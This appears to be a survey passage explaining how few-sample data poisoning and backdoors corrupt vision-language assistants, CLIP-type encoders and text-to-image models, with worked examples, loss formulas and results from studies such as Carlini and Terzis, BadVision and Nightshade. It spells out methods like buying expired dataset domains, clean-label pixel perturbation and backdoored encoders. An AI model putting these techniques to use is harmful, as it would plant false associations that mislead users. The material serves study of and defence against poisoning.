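# Few-sample data poisoning of vision-language assistants

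## How vision-language assistants are trained and how planted data can mislead them

A vision-language assistant is an AI model that takes an image and a question and answers in text. LLaVA, which researchers at two American universities and Microsoft released in 2023, is an early example, and the Qwen-VL series from China is a current one. These models learn from millions of images paired with text, and much of this data comes from people the developer doesn't know. Data poisoning means planting misleading examples in the training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. In a few-sample attack, the attacker plants a small number of image-text pairs to try to change only how the model describes a single person, product or kind of image (the *concept*).

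For example, an attacker might want assistants to describe photographs of the Orvane, an invented electric kettle, as photographs of a gas camping stove. The kettle is the *original concept*, which is what the image really shows, and the stove is the *destination concept*, which is what the attacker wants the model to say it shows. If the attack worked, a customer who uploaded a photo of her Orvane and asked whether she could use it in the kitchen would get a warning about carbon monoxide.

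### From a photograph to an answer

Most vision-language assistants have three parts. A *vision encoder* turns the image into numerical features, a *connector* (also called a projector, adapter or merger) converts those features into a format the language model accepts, and the *language model* writes the answer. Developers often take the encoder from an existing CLIP-type model, which learned to match images with captions.

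Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, describe a typical arrangement. Suppose the customer's photo measures 840 by 560 pixels. The software cuts it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 2,400 of them, and the encoder computes a list of numbers for each. The connector, a small neural network, merges every block of two by two neighbouring squares into one list and gives it the same length as the lists that stand for words inside the language model. That leaves 600 visual tokens. (A token is the unit a language model processes, usually a word or a piece of one.)

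The visual tokens then join the tokens of the question. In Qwen2.5-VL they simply enter the language model's context like any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains. From there the model produces its answer *y* one token at a time, each conditional on the image *I*, the question *x* and the answer so far:

p(y | x, I) = p(y₁ | x, I) × p(y₂ | y₁, x, I) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x, I) × …

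Whether the assistant says "kettle" or "stove" depends on the features that the encoder computes for the photo and on the words that training has associated with similar features. No step in this chain looks the kettle up. Poisoning changes which words are associated with which features.

Some designs differ. In the model presented in *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026), visual tokens stay out of the sequence of words, and the language model accesses them through extra layers. Other designs drop the separate encoder. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) describes a model in which a single layer feeds image patches straight into the main network. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes joining separately trained parts as still the prevailing method, but reports a shift towards training on images from the start, with Gemini and Llama 4 among its examples.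 Research on poisoning has mostly studied the modular design. The benchmark paper *BackdoorVLM* (2025) lists ten attacks in its overview, all of which work by changing one or more of the three parts.

### What each stage of training changes

The first and largest stage, *pretraining*, uses mostly image-text data from the web. *Visual instruction tuning* comes later and makes the model usable as an assistant by training it on images paired with questions and good answers. During these stages, developers often freeze parts of the model, so training adjusts only the rest.

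LLaVA is a simple example of this training process. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) connected an already trained CLIP encoder to an already trained language model with a single matrix. They first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, treating each caption as the correct reply to a request for a brief description. They then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 instruction samples, keeping the encoder frozen in both stages.

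Later developers still trained the connector alone first, but then unfroze more of the model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training only the connector on about 67 billion tokens, then every part on roughly two trillion more. MOSS-VL's connector-only stage used 219.4 million samples, and all later stages, including instruction tuning on 7.6 million samples, updated the full model. In *LoopVL* (2026), however, the encoder remains frozen both while the connector trains alone and while the language model trains with it. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), models that process images from the start of training update every part from the first step.

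An attacker's options depend on which parts of the model stay frozen during training. If the encoder is frozen, planted pairs can't alter the features of an Orvane photo, only the words that the connector and language model attach to them. If anyone can download that frozen encoder, the attacker can also compute the features in advance. If the encoder is trained along with the rest, planted pairs can shift the features too, but the attacker's advance calculations become less dependable because training slightly changes the encoder he studied.

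Training treats a planted pair like any other. For every sample, it changes the adjustable parts so that the given answer becomes more probable. *BackdoorVLM* distinguishes attackers who control the training procedure, and can therefore weight poisoned samples as they like, from attackers who control only the data, whose poisoned samples count the same as clean ones. Few-sample poisoning belongs to the second case, so 100 false pairs have to influence the model despite any opposing effect from the clean pairs.

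### Where outsiders' data enters

The web is the training-data source most open to attackers. The Qwen team collects image-text pairs from web sources, and closed models use web data too. Anthropic's (2026) training-data summary for Claude Opus 5 lists text and images that the company's crawlers gathered between March 2024 and July 2026. Anyone with a website can publish a photo of a kettle with a false caption, though they won't know whether a crawler will collect it or a filter will keep it.

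*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a more reliable way to plant data. Large public datasets such as LAION-400M are distributed as lists of image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of those addresses are on domains whose registration has lapsed. Anyone who buys such a domain can choose which images later users receive, but can't change the captions. Controlling the image may be enough, since a photo of a kettle under an existing caption about camping stoves is a false pair. After the attack was disclosed, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets in the study added checks that detect when an image has changed.

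Developers also process web text before they use it. The Qwen team had a model rewrite captions using both the image and its original text. Such a rewrite could correct "stove" to "kettle" or repeat the mistake in better prose, depending on how much weight the model gives to the original text.

Instruction-tuning data also comes from many outside sources. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) merged more than 200 public datasets into 24 million samples. The datasets came from sharing platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, project websites, and shared links to institutional or personal cloud storage. Human reviewers audited each dataset's conversion and checked random samples, which catches a broken dataset more readily than a few dozen odd entries. The 1.2 million samples used to fine-tune Qwen3-VL also came partly from open datasets and the web. Instruction data can also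 inherit mistakes from the material used to generate it. For LLaVA, a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers from captions and lists of object positions, without the images, so one false caption could have led to several false answers.

Users are the remaining source. OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* adds that this sharing is on by default for personal accounts and off for business plans and developers who use its API. A user can supply material this way, but OpenAI chooses what to train on and in what form, so this route is much less direct than a dataset on a public platform.

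### Kinds of poison pairs

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning as an attack during training. In most known attacks on vision-language assistants, someone instead tampers with the image or question given to a finished model. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) tabulated 65 studies in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* and counted only 11 that target training.

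A *poison pair* is an image-text pair that someone plants in the training data to teach a false association. The text may be a caption or, in instruction data, a question with its answer. In a *dirty-label* pair, the text doesn't match the image, such as a photo of the Orvane with the caption "gas camping stove". This teaches the wrong word directly, but anyone who looks at the pair can see the error.

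In a *clean-label* pair, the caption appears to match the image. For example, a person would see a camping stove in the picture, and the caption calls it one. But the attacker has changed the pixels slightly so that the encoder computes features close to those of the Orvane kettle. In training, the assistant learns to associate those features with words about stoves. When a customer later uploads an ordinary photo of her kettle, the encoder produces similar features and the assistant describes a stove. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, describe Shadowcast, a 2024 attack on assistants, as working this way. NIST uses "clean-label" a little differently, for attacks in which the attacker cannot change the labels at all. With image-text data, the attacker often supplies both the image and the caption, so the test is whether a reviewer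 would notice a mismatch.

Attacks also differ in what sets off the false answer. A *backdoor* is a taught behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as a small patch in the image or an odd phrase in the question. An assistant with a backdoor might describe the Orvane correctly in every photo except those with a yellow square in the corner. Ordinary testing would miss this behaviour, but someone has to get the yellow square into the photo. A *trigger-free attack* works on ordinary, unmodified images of the concept. It suits an attacker who wants to mislead the public about a product, because the attacker doesn't need to alter the photos customers take.

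Researchers don't consistently distinguish these terms. *BackdoorVLM* includes Shadowcast among its backdoor attacks and lists its trigger as "image", although that image is just a normal picture of the concept. NIST's closest category for a trigger-free attack on a product is *subpopulation poisoning*, which targets every member of a group instead of a few chosen samples.

Researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the percentage of test inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker wanted. If an assistant calls the Orvane a stove in 60 of 100 new photos, the rate is 60%. Researchers also need to measure how the model behaves on inputs the attacker didn't target. An assistant that calls every kettle a stove would score just as well, but its users would soon notice that something was wrong.

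### False data in a database the model searches

An assistant can also give a false answer because it retrieved a false document. Suppose a shop connects its assistant to a product database, and someone slips in a page that lists the Orvane as a camping stove. The assistant searches the database, the page enters its context along with the photo, and the answer repeats the error. The model hasn't changed, though many people would call this poisoning too. NIST treats control over training data as a separate attacker capability from control over resources that a system takes in while it runs.

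The remedies also differ: deleting the false page from the shop's database ends the problem with the next question, but deleting a poison pair from a dataset doesn't fix a model that has already trained on it. A single retrieved page can decide an answer if the search ranks it first, whereas the effect of 100 poison pairs is diluted by all the clean ones in training. Numbers measured in one setting are therefore a poor guide to the other.

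Both can affect the same product. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL to run image and text searches when it encounters unfamiliar things, which could include an obscure kettle. Such a search might correct an assistant's poisoned association, or it might supply a second false source.

### How few is few?

Papers on poisoning measure the size of an attack in three ways. The *poison count* is the number of poison pairs, the *poison rate* is that number divided by the size of the whole dataset, and the *concept share* is that number divided by the amount of clean data about the concept.

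Suppose a dataset of 1,000,000 pairs has 5,000 clean pairs that show the Orvane, and the attacker plants 100 pairs. The poison rate is 100 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.01%. The concept share is 100 ÷ 5,000, or 2%, which is 200 times the poison rate. The table compares this case with three invented variations.

| Case | All pairs | Clean pairs showing the Orvane | Poison count | Poison rate | Concept share |
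|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 2% |
| Obscure product | 1,000,000 | 50 | 100 | 0.01% | 200% |
| Larger dataset, same count | 100,000,000 | 500,000 | 100 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Larger dataset, same rate | 100,000,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

At a poison rate of 0.01%, an attacker may thus have one-fiftieth as much material on the chosen subject as everyone else combined, or twice as much. In a large dataset, that rate can also mean a lot of work for the attacker. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, which is about 40,000 images.

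The count shows how many poison pairs an attacker has to make and place. The rate indicates how likely a random inspection is to find any of them. Someone who draws 1,000 pairs at random from the starting example has roughly a one in ten chance of finding at least one poison pair. An inspector who looked only at pictures of the Orvane would be far more likely to find dirty-label pairs, which use those pictures, but would miss clean-label pairs, because their pictures look like stoves.

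Concept share most closely reflects the competition in training between pairs that link a set of features to "kettle" and pairs that link the same features to "stove". Pairs about dogs or bridges presumably have little effect on that competition. But the share depends on which data count as being about the concept. If the dataset also holds 200,000 pictures of other kettles, and these count as clean data, the share in the starting example falls from 2% to 0.05%. The share also depends on the training stage. LLaVA's 158,000 instruction samples might not include any pictures of a given kettle, which would leave no clean samples to divide by, even though the encoder's pretraining data may include many.

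Such data contains many rare subjects. The Qwen team describes real-world entities as long-tailed, meaning that a few prominent ones appear often and most appear rarely. *Concept sparsity* means that any one concept has few training examples, even in a very large dataset. In 2023, researchers argued from this sparsity that a fairly small number of poisoned examples per concept could be enough to corrupt text-to-image models, which generate pictures from descriptions.

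Assistants work in the opposite direction, from pictures to words, often through an encoder that was trained separately and may stay fixed. It is an open question whether the same pattern holds for them. Suppose 100 poisoned pairs are enough to make the assistant in the starting example call the Orvane a stove. If success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, the same 100 should still work when the dataset and its clean kettle pictures grow a hundredfold, but if it depends on their share, the attacker needs 10,000.

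## 2021 to 2022: A handful of pairs misleads image-text matching models

Researchers first showed few-sample poisoning of image-text data on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in January 2021. CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image, which lets people sort photos into categories or search a collection by description. It doesn't write text, but assistants often reuse its vision encoder, so an error planted in a CLIP-type model could reach an assistant that never trained on the false image-caption pairs.

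### How contrastive training works

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web to train CLIP. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term. Each term therefore supplies at most 0.005% of the data, although one subject can appear under several terms.

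CLIP combines a vision encoder with a text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of numbers as long as the one for the image. These lists are called *embeddings*. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and around 0 when they are unrelated. *Contrastive training* repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of N image-text pairs.
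2. Compute the similarity of every image to every caption in the batch, which gives N × N values.
3. Adjust both encoders so that the N real pairs become more similar and the N² − N other combinations less similar.

Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared over a billion combinations. *VeCLIP* (2023) gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For image *i* it is:

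Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ) ]

Here sᵢₖ is the similarity of image *i* to caption *k*, and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the model distinguishes between similarities. The fraction in brackets is the probability pᵢᵢ that the model gives to image *i*'s own caption. A matching term does the same for each caption over all the images.

The formula does not take into account whether a caption is true. Differentiating it shows that a training step pulls the image towards its own caption with a strength proportional to 1 − pᵢᵢ, so the pull is stronger when the pair fits poorly. The step also pushes the image away from every other caption *k* in proportion to pᵢₖ.

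Suppose an attacker pairs a photo of the Orvane kettle with the caption "gas camping stove", and the batch also contains captions about an electric kettle and a dog. The photo's similarities to the stove, kettle and dog captions are 0.1, 0.3 and 0. With τ at 0.07, the value Radford and colleagues started with, the model gives the stove caption a probability of 5% and the kettle caption 93%. The false pair pulls the photo towards "stove" with a strength of 0.95 and pushes it away from "kettle" with a strength of 0.93. If the photo had been paired with the kettle caption, the pull would have been only 0.07, because the model already matches the photo to that caption well.

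One false pair can thus pull about 14 times as hard as a true pair that the model has already learned. This advantage shrinks during training because, as the photo moves towards the stove captions, the true kettle pairs fit less well and pull harder. A single false pair therefore won't move the photo far against 5,000 true ones. But if a photo appears in the training data only with false captions, no true pairs pull it back.

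### One photograph among three million pairs

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested an attack on image-text matching models. The attacker picks one photo and a wrong category for it, then adds several copies of the photo to the training data, each with a different caption about the wrong category. These pairs are dirty-label, meaning the captions visibly don't match the photo, but nobody reviews such large datasets by hand.

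The attacker varies the captions so that training moves the photo's embedding rather than the captions' embeddings. Training can fit a false pair by moving either one towards the other, but only moving the photo's embedding helps the attacker. When one photo is paired with many different captions, moving its embedding is simpler than moving all of theirs.

Carlini and Terzis trained open-source versions of CLIP from scratch on two collections of web images, Conceptual Captions with 3 million pairs and a subset of YFCC with 15 million. They drew the target photo at random from images held back from training, and the wrong category from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images. They planted between 1 and 512 poison pairs. The attack succeeded if the trained model, choosing among all 1,000 categories, assigned the photo to that wrong category.

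Three poison pairs among the 3 million succeeded about 40% of the time, and 15 among the 15 million about 20%. The poison rate is 0.0001% in both cases. If success depended only on that rate, the two figures should match, and if it depended only on the number of poison pairs, the figure for the larger dataset should be higher. The results fit neither pattern, but the comparison is weak because the datasets differ in more than size. Carlini and Terzis also measured success over 32 models, so each figure has a standard error of seven to nine percentage points.

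They also trained a separate, simple classifier on the image embeddings alone, and it was fooled whenever CLIP was. The error was therefore in the vision encoder, the part that assistants reuse.

However, the attack targeted one particular image, so the attacker has to know in advance which photo the model will see and plant that same photo. For the Orvane, this might work on the manufacturer's official product picture, which shops copy unchanged. The experiment didn't test whether a customer's own snapshot of the same kettle would also be misidentified as a stove. Carlini and Terzis explained their success by overfitting, the tendency of models to memorise individual training examples, and a model can memorise one picture without changing how it represents kettles in general. The data also contained no correctly captioned copies of the photo to counteract the false captions.

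### A patch that works on any photograph

In the same paper, Carlini and Terzis test a backdoor attack meant to make the model assign any image with a small checkerboard patch to a category the attacker chose. They put the patch, which covered less than 1% of the picture, on many different photos and gave these photos captions about that category. With 300 poison pairs among 3 million, a rate of 0.01%, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time. It needed a hundred times as many pairs as the attack on a single photo because the model had to learn a rule that holds across images.

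The two poisoning rates belong to attacks with different scopes. The targeted attack, which needs only 0.0001%, gives control over one image, whereas the attack with the higher rate gives control over every image that carries the patch. Later papers often quote the two rates side by side. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), for example, calls the targeted attack "even more effective" because of its lower rate.

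Carlini and Terzis then varied the size of the dataset. To save computing time, they measured how similar the embeddings of patched images became instead of counting successful attacks. With 300 poison pairs, the effect was about the same whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or 3 million. With 75 poison pairs, the effect stayed strong up to 1 million pairs and weakened at 2 million and 3 million. They concluded that the dataset can grow without weakening the attack as long as the number of poison pairs exceeds some threshold.

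This result suggests that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the dataset, but it may apply only to backdoors. Ordinary photos don't contain the checkerboard, so a larger dataset adds no pairs that contradict the false rule. In a trigger-free attack on the Orvane kettle, a larger dataset would normally include more correctly captioned pictures of the kettle.

Larger models also learned the backdoor more reliably. A vision model with 1 million parameters never learned it, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. The encoder in LLaVA has about 300 million parameters.

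### From one image to a whole class

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) attacked whole classes of things without using a trigger, and also poisoned the text side. They tested this on image search, in which a user types a description and the model ranks the available pictures by their similarity to it. They further trained OpenAI's finished CLIP on two smaller datasets, Flickr-PASCAL and COCO, after mixing in false pairs.

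Attack I links the captions of one class to a single picture from another, so that a search for sheep returns a particular picture of an aeroplane. Attack II links the captions to the whole target class, and the researchers tested it on captions and pictures that hadn't appeared in training. Attack III plants two of these class-to-class links at once. The table shows how often the target picture, or any picture from the target class for attacks II and III, appeared in the first ten search results. The baseline is the same rate without the attack.

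| Attack | Dataset | Poison rate | Baseline | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: sheep captions to one aeroplane picture | Flickr-PASCAL | 0.08% | 3% | 97% |
| I: boat captions to one dog picture | COCO | 0.24% | 4% | 78% |
| II: sheep captions to aeroplanes | Flickr-PASCAL | 0.08% | 20% | 94% |
| II: boat captions to dogs | COCO | 0.24% | 12% | 52% |
| III: sheep to aeroplanes, and sofas to birds | Flickr-PASCAL | 0.16% | 22% and 21% | 98% and 55% |
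| III: boats to dogs, and zebras to trains | COCO | 0.52% | 12% and 3% | 60% and 52% |

The first two attacks used 125 poisoned pairs in Flickr-PASCAL and 1,420 in COCO. Normal searches worked about as well as before.

This measure is easy to satisfy, since one dog among ten results counts as a success even if the other nine show boats. An assistant gives one answer, so the first search result is a closer comparison. In attack II, the first result was an aeroplane for 28% of the sheep captions, but a dog for only about 1% of the boat captions. The 1,420 false pairs on COCO therefore moved dogs well up the results for boat captions, but rarely to first place.

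The poison rates also don't show how much false material there was about each subject. PASCAL has 50 pictures per class with five captions each, and Yang and colleagues used half of the pictures for training, which gave 125 clean pairs labelled as sheep, the same as the number of poison pairs. The unlabelled Flickr pictures probably include a few more sheep, but the concept share must still have been close to 100%, even though the poison rate was only 0.08%.

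Other results in the paper also suggest that the share matters. When Yang and colleagues cut COCO to a half and a quarter of its size and reduced the poison in proportion, the attack worked about equally well with far fewer false pairs. Attacks with people as the destination worked less well. Many pictures labelled as chairs or television sets also show people, so the data held many more correct pictures of people than the labels indicated, and these diluted the poison. However, the attack didn't always need a share as high as 100%. On Flickr-PASCAL, a poison rate of 0.03%, or about 50 pairs, brought the first aeroplane up to around sixth place.

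Targeting a whole concept seems harder than targeting a single image. Carlini and Terzis needed three pairs for a 40% success rate on one photo, while Yang and colleagues used 125 pairs, about 800 times as large a share of the training data, for a 28% chance of a wrong first result on one class. The comparison is rough because one team trained from scratch and tested classification, while the other altered a finished model and tested search. Attacks I and II allow a fairer comparison, since they used the same number of pairs on the same data. Changing the target from one dog picture to dogs in general lowered success on COCO from 78% to 52%, even though any of 50 dogs now counted. On Flickr-PASCAL, the change made little difference.

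Yang and colleagues also froze each encoder in turn. When both encoders could change, a search for sheep returned the first aeroplane at position 2.2 on average. The position was 3.0 when only the vision encoder could change, 3.5 when only the text encoder could, and around 48 when neither could. False pairs can therefore corrupt either encoder. Developers who build an assistant keep the vision encoder and usually discard CLIP's text encoder, which removes part of the error. But the result with the vision encoder frozen suggests that freezing an assistant's vision encoder wouldn't be enough to protect the assistant.

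### Captions that suit the false subject

Later work made the single-image attack more reliable by choosing better captions. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (*ToxicTextCLIP*, 2025) noticed that captions about a destination class often mention things that have little to do with it. A model learns the intended link better from a caption that places a camping stove beside a tent than from one that places it on an office desk. They ranked captions by how well the background suited the class, and used a language model guided by images to write more.

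They needed the extra captions because, in a collection of about a million pairs, more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than the 30 captions that an attack might require. This concept sparsity usually helps an attacker, but here it also left the attacker short of captions.

Yao and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, with 35 false captions for each of 24 target photos. Their attack succeeded on 23 of the 24, compared with 15 for Yang and colleagues' method. Their attack also succeeded on more than 60% of the targets against each of three defences designed for CLIP. The targets were again individual photos, so the improvement doesn't show that a whole concept has become easier to attack.

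The same paper demonstrates text backdoors, in which a rare word or an added sentence in a search query brings up pictures of boats. About 50 to 75 poison pairs were enough to put a boat among the first five to ten results more than 80% of the time. An assistant that reuses only CLIP's vision encoder wouldn't directly inherit this kind of trigger.

### From a compromised encoder to an assistant

Current assistants still rely on encoders of this family. Google's SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP, was the encoder in all nine top-ranked combinations in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the Qwen team started Qwen3-VL's encoder from the official SigLIP 2 files and trained it further. The model in *Grounded 3D-Aware Spatial Vision-Language Modeling* (2026) keeps its SigLIP encoder frozen through both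 training stages, so any flaw in that encoder would remain in the finished model. Further training might weaken such a flaw, since Yang and colleagues found that a short round of training on clean data removed most of their attack's effect.

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for an attacker to exploit this reuse. The attacker can poison web data that someone else uses to train an encoder, or tamper with an encoder directly and publish it for others to download. The second method has produced much stronger results on assistants.

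The clearest example is BadVision, which Liu and Zhang (2025) presented in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*. The attacker downloads a clean encoder, chooses a target image, such as a picture of a cat, and computes one faint pattern of pixel changes. The attacker then retrains the encoder so that adding the pattern to any photo yields almost the same features as the target image. The retraining also keeps the features of ordinary photos close to what they were, so the encoder seems normal in use.

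Liu and Zhang placed such encoders in two assistants, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. When a photo contained the pattern, the assistant described the attacker's image 98% to 100% of the time. In one example, LLaVA described a photo of a bus as a painting of a smiling woman, possibly the Mona Lisa. On ordinary photos, LLaVA's scores fell by only 1.4 points on average. The researchers also moved the encoder unchanged into a larger version of LLaVA, where the attack worked every time.

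This shows that an assistant will describe whatever its encoder outputs, but the attack didn't use planted data. The attacker ran the training with a custom loss function, and someone still had to add the pattern to each photo. BadEncoder, an older attack that Liu and Zhang adapted for comparison, also retrains the encoder. It succeeded about 99% of the time on MiniGPT-4 but only about 2% on LLaVA.

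Surveys don't always distinguish attacks that poison training data from those that change the encoder's parameters directly. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) separates them, but *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists BadEncoder, BadVision and BadCLIP, an attack on CLIP, together as threats from shared encoders. *BadCLIP++* (2026), the follow-up to BadCLIP, reports near-perfect success with a poison rate of 0.3%, but it optimises the model as well as the data, and that rate would mean 9,000 pairs in a dataset of 3 million. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the threat to the connector, which developers may also download ready-made from strangers.

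Liu and Zhang tested the effect of planted data alone by applying Carlini and Terzis's backdoor method and BadCLIP to two CLIP encoders, then measuring how closely photos with the trigger resembled the target image. The average similarity rose from 0.12 to about 0.13 on one encoder and from 0.23 to at most 0.27 on the other. BadVision reached 0.85 on a larger CLIP encoder. Liu and Zhang suggest that captions contain too little detail to reproduce a particular picture, and that an attacker who controls only the data can't predict which features the encoder will learn.

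That is good evidence against planting a detailed false scene through data alone. It is weaker evidence against planting a false name, because an assistant could call the Orvane a stove even if its features didn't match those of any particular stove picture. But a false name might also fail to reach the assistant. Contrastive training acts on a short summary of the image, often 512 numbers, while assistants use a much longer set of features from inside the encoder, which can exceed 40,000 numbers. A false caption might shift the summary and leave much of the rest intact. In their check, Liu and Zhang compared only features and did not connect the data-poisoned encoders to a language model to ask it what the photos showed.

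## 2023: Text-to-image models and the number of poisons per concept

Text-to-image models, which draw pictures from written descriptions, provided the first strong evidence that about 100 poison pairs can change how a large model treats a whole concept, without a trigger. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presented an attack that makes a model draw the wrong thing for a chosen word, such as a cat for "dog". Earlier attacks typically needed close to 20% of the training data to be poison, which would be 120 million pairs in a collection of 600 million.

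### How these models link words to pictures

Most text-to-image models are *latent diffusion models*. During training, an image encoder compresses a picture into numerical features, and the software adds random noise to them. The model then has to predict that noise from the noisy features and the caption. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, write the loss as the average over training examples of:

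‖ ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y)) ‖²

Here ε is the added noise, z_t the noisy features at noise level *t*, τ(y) the encoded caption, and ε_θ the model's prediction. A caption helps the model predict the noise only if it describes what the picture contains, so the model gradually links the word "kettle" to the features of kettles. To draw a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's words.

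Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that developers usually keep the image and text encoders frozen while training the rest of the model. An attacker who has the image encoder can therefore compute a picture's features in advance, much as with an assistant whose vision encoder is frozen.

### Most concepts are rare

Shan and colleagues based their attack on concept sparsity, which they measured in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million image-text pairs. They treated every noun in the captions as a concept. Over 92% of these concepts each appeared in under 0.04% of the images, or fewer than 240,000.

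This *word frequency* misses captions that deal with a concept without naming it, such as a caption about a puppy, which also teaches a model something about dogs. The researchers therefore also computed a *semantic frequency*, which counts every pair whose caption is close enough in meaning to the concept according to CLIP's text encoder. "Night" appears in 0.22% of captions but has a semantic frequency of 1.69%, while "alien" only goes from 0.0087% to 0.012%. Even by semantic frequency, over 92% of concepts are below 0.2%.

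In a test on 15 objects, poisoning worked better on the sparser ones, and its success tracked semantic frequency more closely than word frequency. An attacker who picks an unusual word therefore gains little if the data contain many near-synonyms. This applies to the Orvane because kettles are common, even though its name may be rare.

### From 1,000 mismatched pairs to 100 optimised ones

The researchers began with plain dirty-label pairs. To make a model draw a camping stove when someone asks for a kettle, an attacker would pair captions about kettles with pictures of stoves. The attack took about 500 to 1,000 pairs per concept. In their examples from Stable Diffusion XL, the change was obvious at 1,000 pairs but not at 500.

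Nightshade, the optimised attack, uses clean-label pairs. The attacker picks captions that are clearly about kettles and has a text-to-image model generate a typical picture of a stove. The attacker then slightly changes the pixels of real kettle photos until the image encoder gives them nearly the same features as the generated stove. A person still sees a kettle with a fitting caption, but the model trains on the word "kettle" together with the features of a stove.

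Shan and colleagues tested this on 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles) and four models. They trained one model from scratch on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, were pretrained models that they trained further on new data. With 50 poison pairs for a concept, the attack success rate was 70% to 80%, and with 200 it exceeded 84%. The researchers put the requirement at about 100 pairs, less than a fifth of the number needed with mismatched pairs.

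They used a CLIP model to sort each generated picture into one of the concepts, and counted the attack as a success if the result wasn't the concept in the prompt. They also had human raters judge whether pictures matched their prompts. Both measures are lenient, because a smear of colours counts as a success just as a picture of a stove does. An assistant that answered a question about a kettle with gibberish would be broken, but it wouldn't be spreading the attacker's claim.

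### Why a few consistent pairs outweigh many varied ones

Fifty false pairs can compete with thousands of true ones because, Shan and colleagues explain, the false pairs are more consistent with each other. Real photos of kettles vary in angle, background and style, and their captions mention different things. Each pair therefore changes the model in a somewhat different direction, and many of these changes cancel out. The poison pairs all link the same word to nearly the same features, so their effects add up.

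Some simple arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose each poison pair pushes "kettle" towards stove features with a strength of 1. A clean pair pushes towards kettle features with a strength of only 0.02, because the model already fits it fairly well and most of its effect goes into details such as the kitchen behind the kettle. Then 45 poison pairs would balance 2,250 clean ones. (The 0.02 is chosen for illustration. Nobody measured it.)

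In this picture, the number of poison pairs needed grows in proportion to the clean data. It would grow more slowly if the clean pairs pushed in purely random directions. The sum of *n* random pushes grows only with the square root of *n*, so four times as much clean data would only double the number of poison pairs needed. The growth rate is therefore evidence of what the clean pairs contribute.

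Agreement between poison pairs has a drawback, though. Jang and colleagues, a separate team at KAIST in South Korea, tried Nightshade with a single cat picture as the target for many photos of dogs. The poisoned model reproduced that one cat, even when they asked for a dog playing in a pool. When they used varied cat pictures instead, the attack either failed or badly damaged image quality. They show example pictures but give no success rates, so it is unclear how often this happens. The results suggest that part of Nightshade's strength comes from teaching the model a single picture rather than a whole concept.

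Someone attacking an assistant might avoid this problem, since nobody would find it strange if the assistant used the same phrase, "gas camping stove", every time. The input side is harder for the attacker, because customers' photos of kettles vary far more than the word "kettle" does.

### The 2% result

For the model trained from scratch, Shan and colleagues varied the amount of clean data related to the concept and recorded how many poison pairs the attack needed. The need rose linearly, at about 2% of the related clean data:

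poison pairs needed ≈ 0.02 × related clean pairs

A concept with 2,260 related clean pairs would thus need about 45 poison pairs (0.02 × 2,260). In a training set of a million pairs, the poison rate would be only 0.0045%, less than 1/400 of the 2% concept share.

The linear growth fits the idea that clean pairs all push the model weakly in the same direction. It also means that the number of poison pairs needed isn't fixed at about 100. A concept with a semantic frequency of 0.2% in a collection of 600 million pairs has 1.2 million related pairs. If the 2% rule still holds at that size, corrupting the concept in a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic would take roughly 24,000 poison pairs. The experiment covered only one fairly small model, and the later studies of Nightshade described below didn't repeat the measurement.

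### Training a finished model further

The three larger models, by contrast, had already been trained on an average of about 986,000 clean samples related to each concept. The researchers then trained them on 100,000 new pairs (50,000 according to an appendix to the paper) with the poison mixed in. About 100 poison pairs per concept were enough, whereas the attacker would have needed nearly 20,000 if the 2% rule applied to all of a model's training data.

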